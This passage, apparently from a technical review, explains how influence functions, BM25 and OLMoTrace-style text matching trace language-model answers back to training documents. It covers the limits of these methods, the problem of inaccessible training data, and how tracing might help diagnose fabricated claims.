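At best, 26% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact for the Wikipedia model and 35% for the Common Corpus model. TrackStar did best on facts, closely followed by K-FAC, and gradient similarity did worst. Sentences picked at random from the 5 million would hardly ever name both parts, so the scores are informative. But the same methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for sentences like "There are few cars".

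Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the sentences K-FAC had ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model. Only 19% named both parts of the fact, and 66% named just one, such as Paris without France. A few had the right relation but the wrong subject, such as the capital of Germany, or contained only a phrase like "capital of". About 22% had no verb, for example "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the high ranking of these verbless sentences to gradient scaling, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

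It is unclear how many of the one-name sentences are errors. They are far more common than sentences with both names, and they can make an answer more probable by making its name more familiar. The retraining doesn't settle the question, because it removed many one-name sentences along with the two-name ones. It also removed the sentences for all the learned facts at once, so it shows that the group mattered but not which sentences in it did.

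BM25 did worse than the influence functions on facts in this test, although it had been better at finding supporting text in the earlier tests with real facts. It did worse because the test compares a true statement with a false one, and the two differ only in "France" and "Germany". In a keyword search, the words they share cancel out, so any sentence about France ranks highly. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the true statement alone.

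The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that influence functions might find more supporting sentences in larger models.

### Matching the words of an answer

Text matching does not use gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the full training text of the open OLMo models for word sequences that also appear in an answer. For one of these models, that text has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

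OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. For each token in the answer, it finds the longest stretch starting there that appears word for word in the training text. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest tokens, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

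In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training text, and the user could open a matching document and usually follow a link to the original web page. This helps the user check the fact, because they can see the context and judge the source.

A match proves only that the training text contained those words, not that they are true or that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. A false sentence can also consist entirely of matching pieces. "The guitarist John Williams" and "was born in New York" surely both appear in many documents, but a model that joined them would be wrong.

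A missing match is weak evidence that a fact is absent from the training data, because a document can state the same fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that renaming the variables in a program is enough to break long matches into short pieces that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

Searching by meaning handles rewording better, but it can confuse a document on the right topic with one that contains the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested this by training nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. It also included decoys that kept an article's subject and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. Some questions were plain and others were disguised, for instance as role-play. The best of eleven standard search methods put a supporting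 document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranking program trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time. A real training set has billions of documents, many of them as close to the right one as these decoys.

### Access to the training text

All these methods need the training text, and influence functions also need the model's weights. But the developers of most leading models don't disclose their training data, as Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dreaming Up Authors*. The researchers studied why GPT-4o and two other models name the wrong authors for scientific papers, and had to use citation counts to estimate how often each paper appeared in training. They could search two open collections of training text for the papers' titles, but small differences in capitalisation and punctuation changed the number of matches.

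A company can trace its own models' claims to training documents. Most of Ruis's team worked at Cohere or had done the research there, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the training data is proprietary. A user without access can still search the web for a supporting document. This is often enough to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the document was in the training data or whether it influenced the answer.

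### What tracing could show about a fabricated claim

Training documents influence everything a model writes, including fabricated claims, but there may be no document that supports a fabricated claim. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of their model's answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the test expected "comedian" as Ricky Gervais's occupation, and the model answered "actor".

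Most of the other top passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model said that the word "Présent" was English instead of French, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in" English and other languages. The page has no information about the word, but its repeated mentions of English could have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about a language, which would be popularity bias from a single document.

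Tracing could therefore help identify why a model fabricated a claim. If the influential documents state the same falsehood, the model probably copied it. If they are about a more famous person with the same name, overshadowing is more likely. If they have nothing in common with the question except the type of answer it asks for, the model was probably guessing. None of these studies tested how reliably influence scores can be used to distinguish these causes.

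It is harder to show that no supporting document exists. TrackStar missed supporting passages for almost half of the true facts in its test, so finding none in its top ten results is weak evidence that a claim has no source. A thorough text search is better suited to this. For DeepSeek-V3's claim that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, someone with the training text could check every document that names Kalai. Even if none of them gave that date, an influence function would rank some document first, perhaps a biography of somebody else born on 3 July, and a reader could mistake it for the source.

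The documents behind a fabricated claim may also contain no errors. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that true sentences about Warsaw kept their first model from choosing Prague as the Czech capital.
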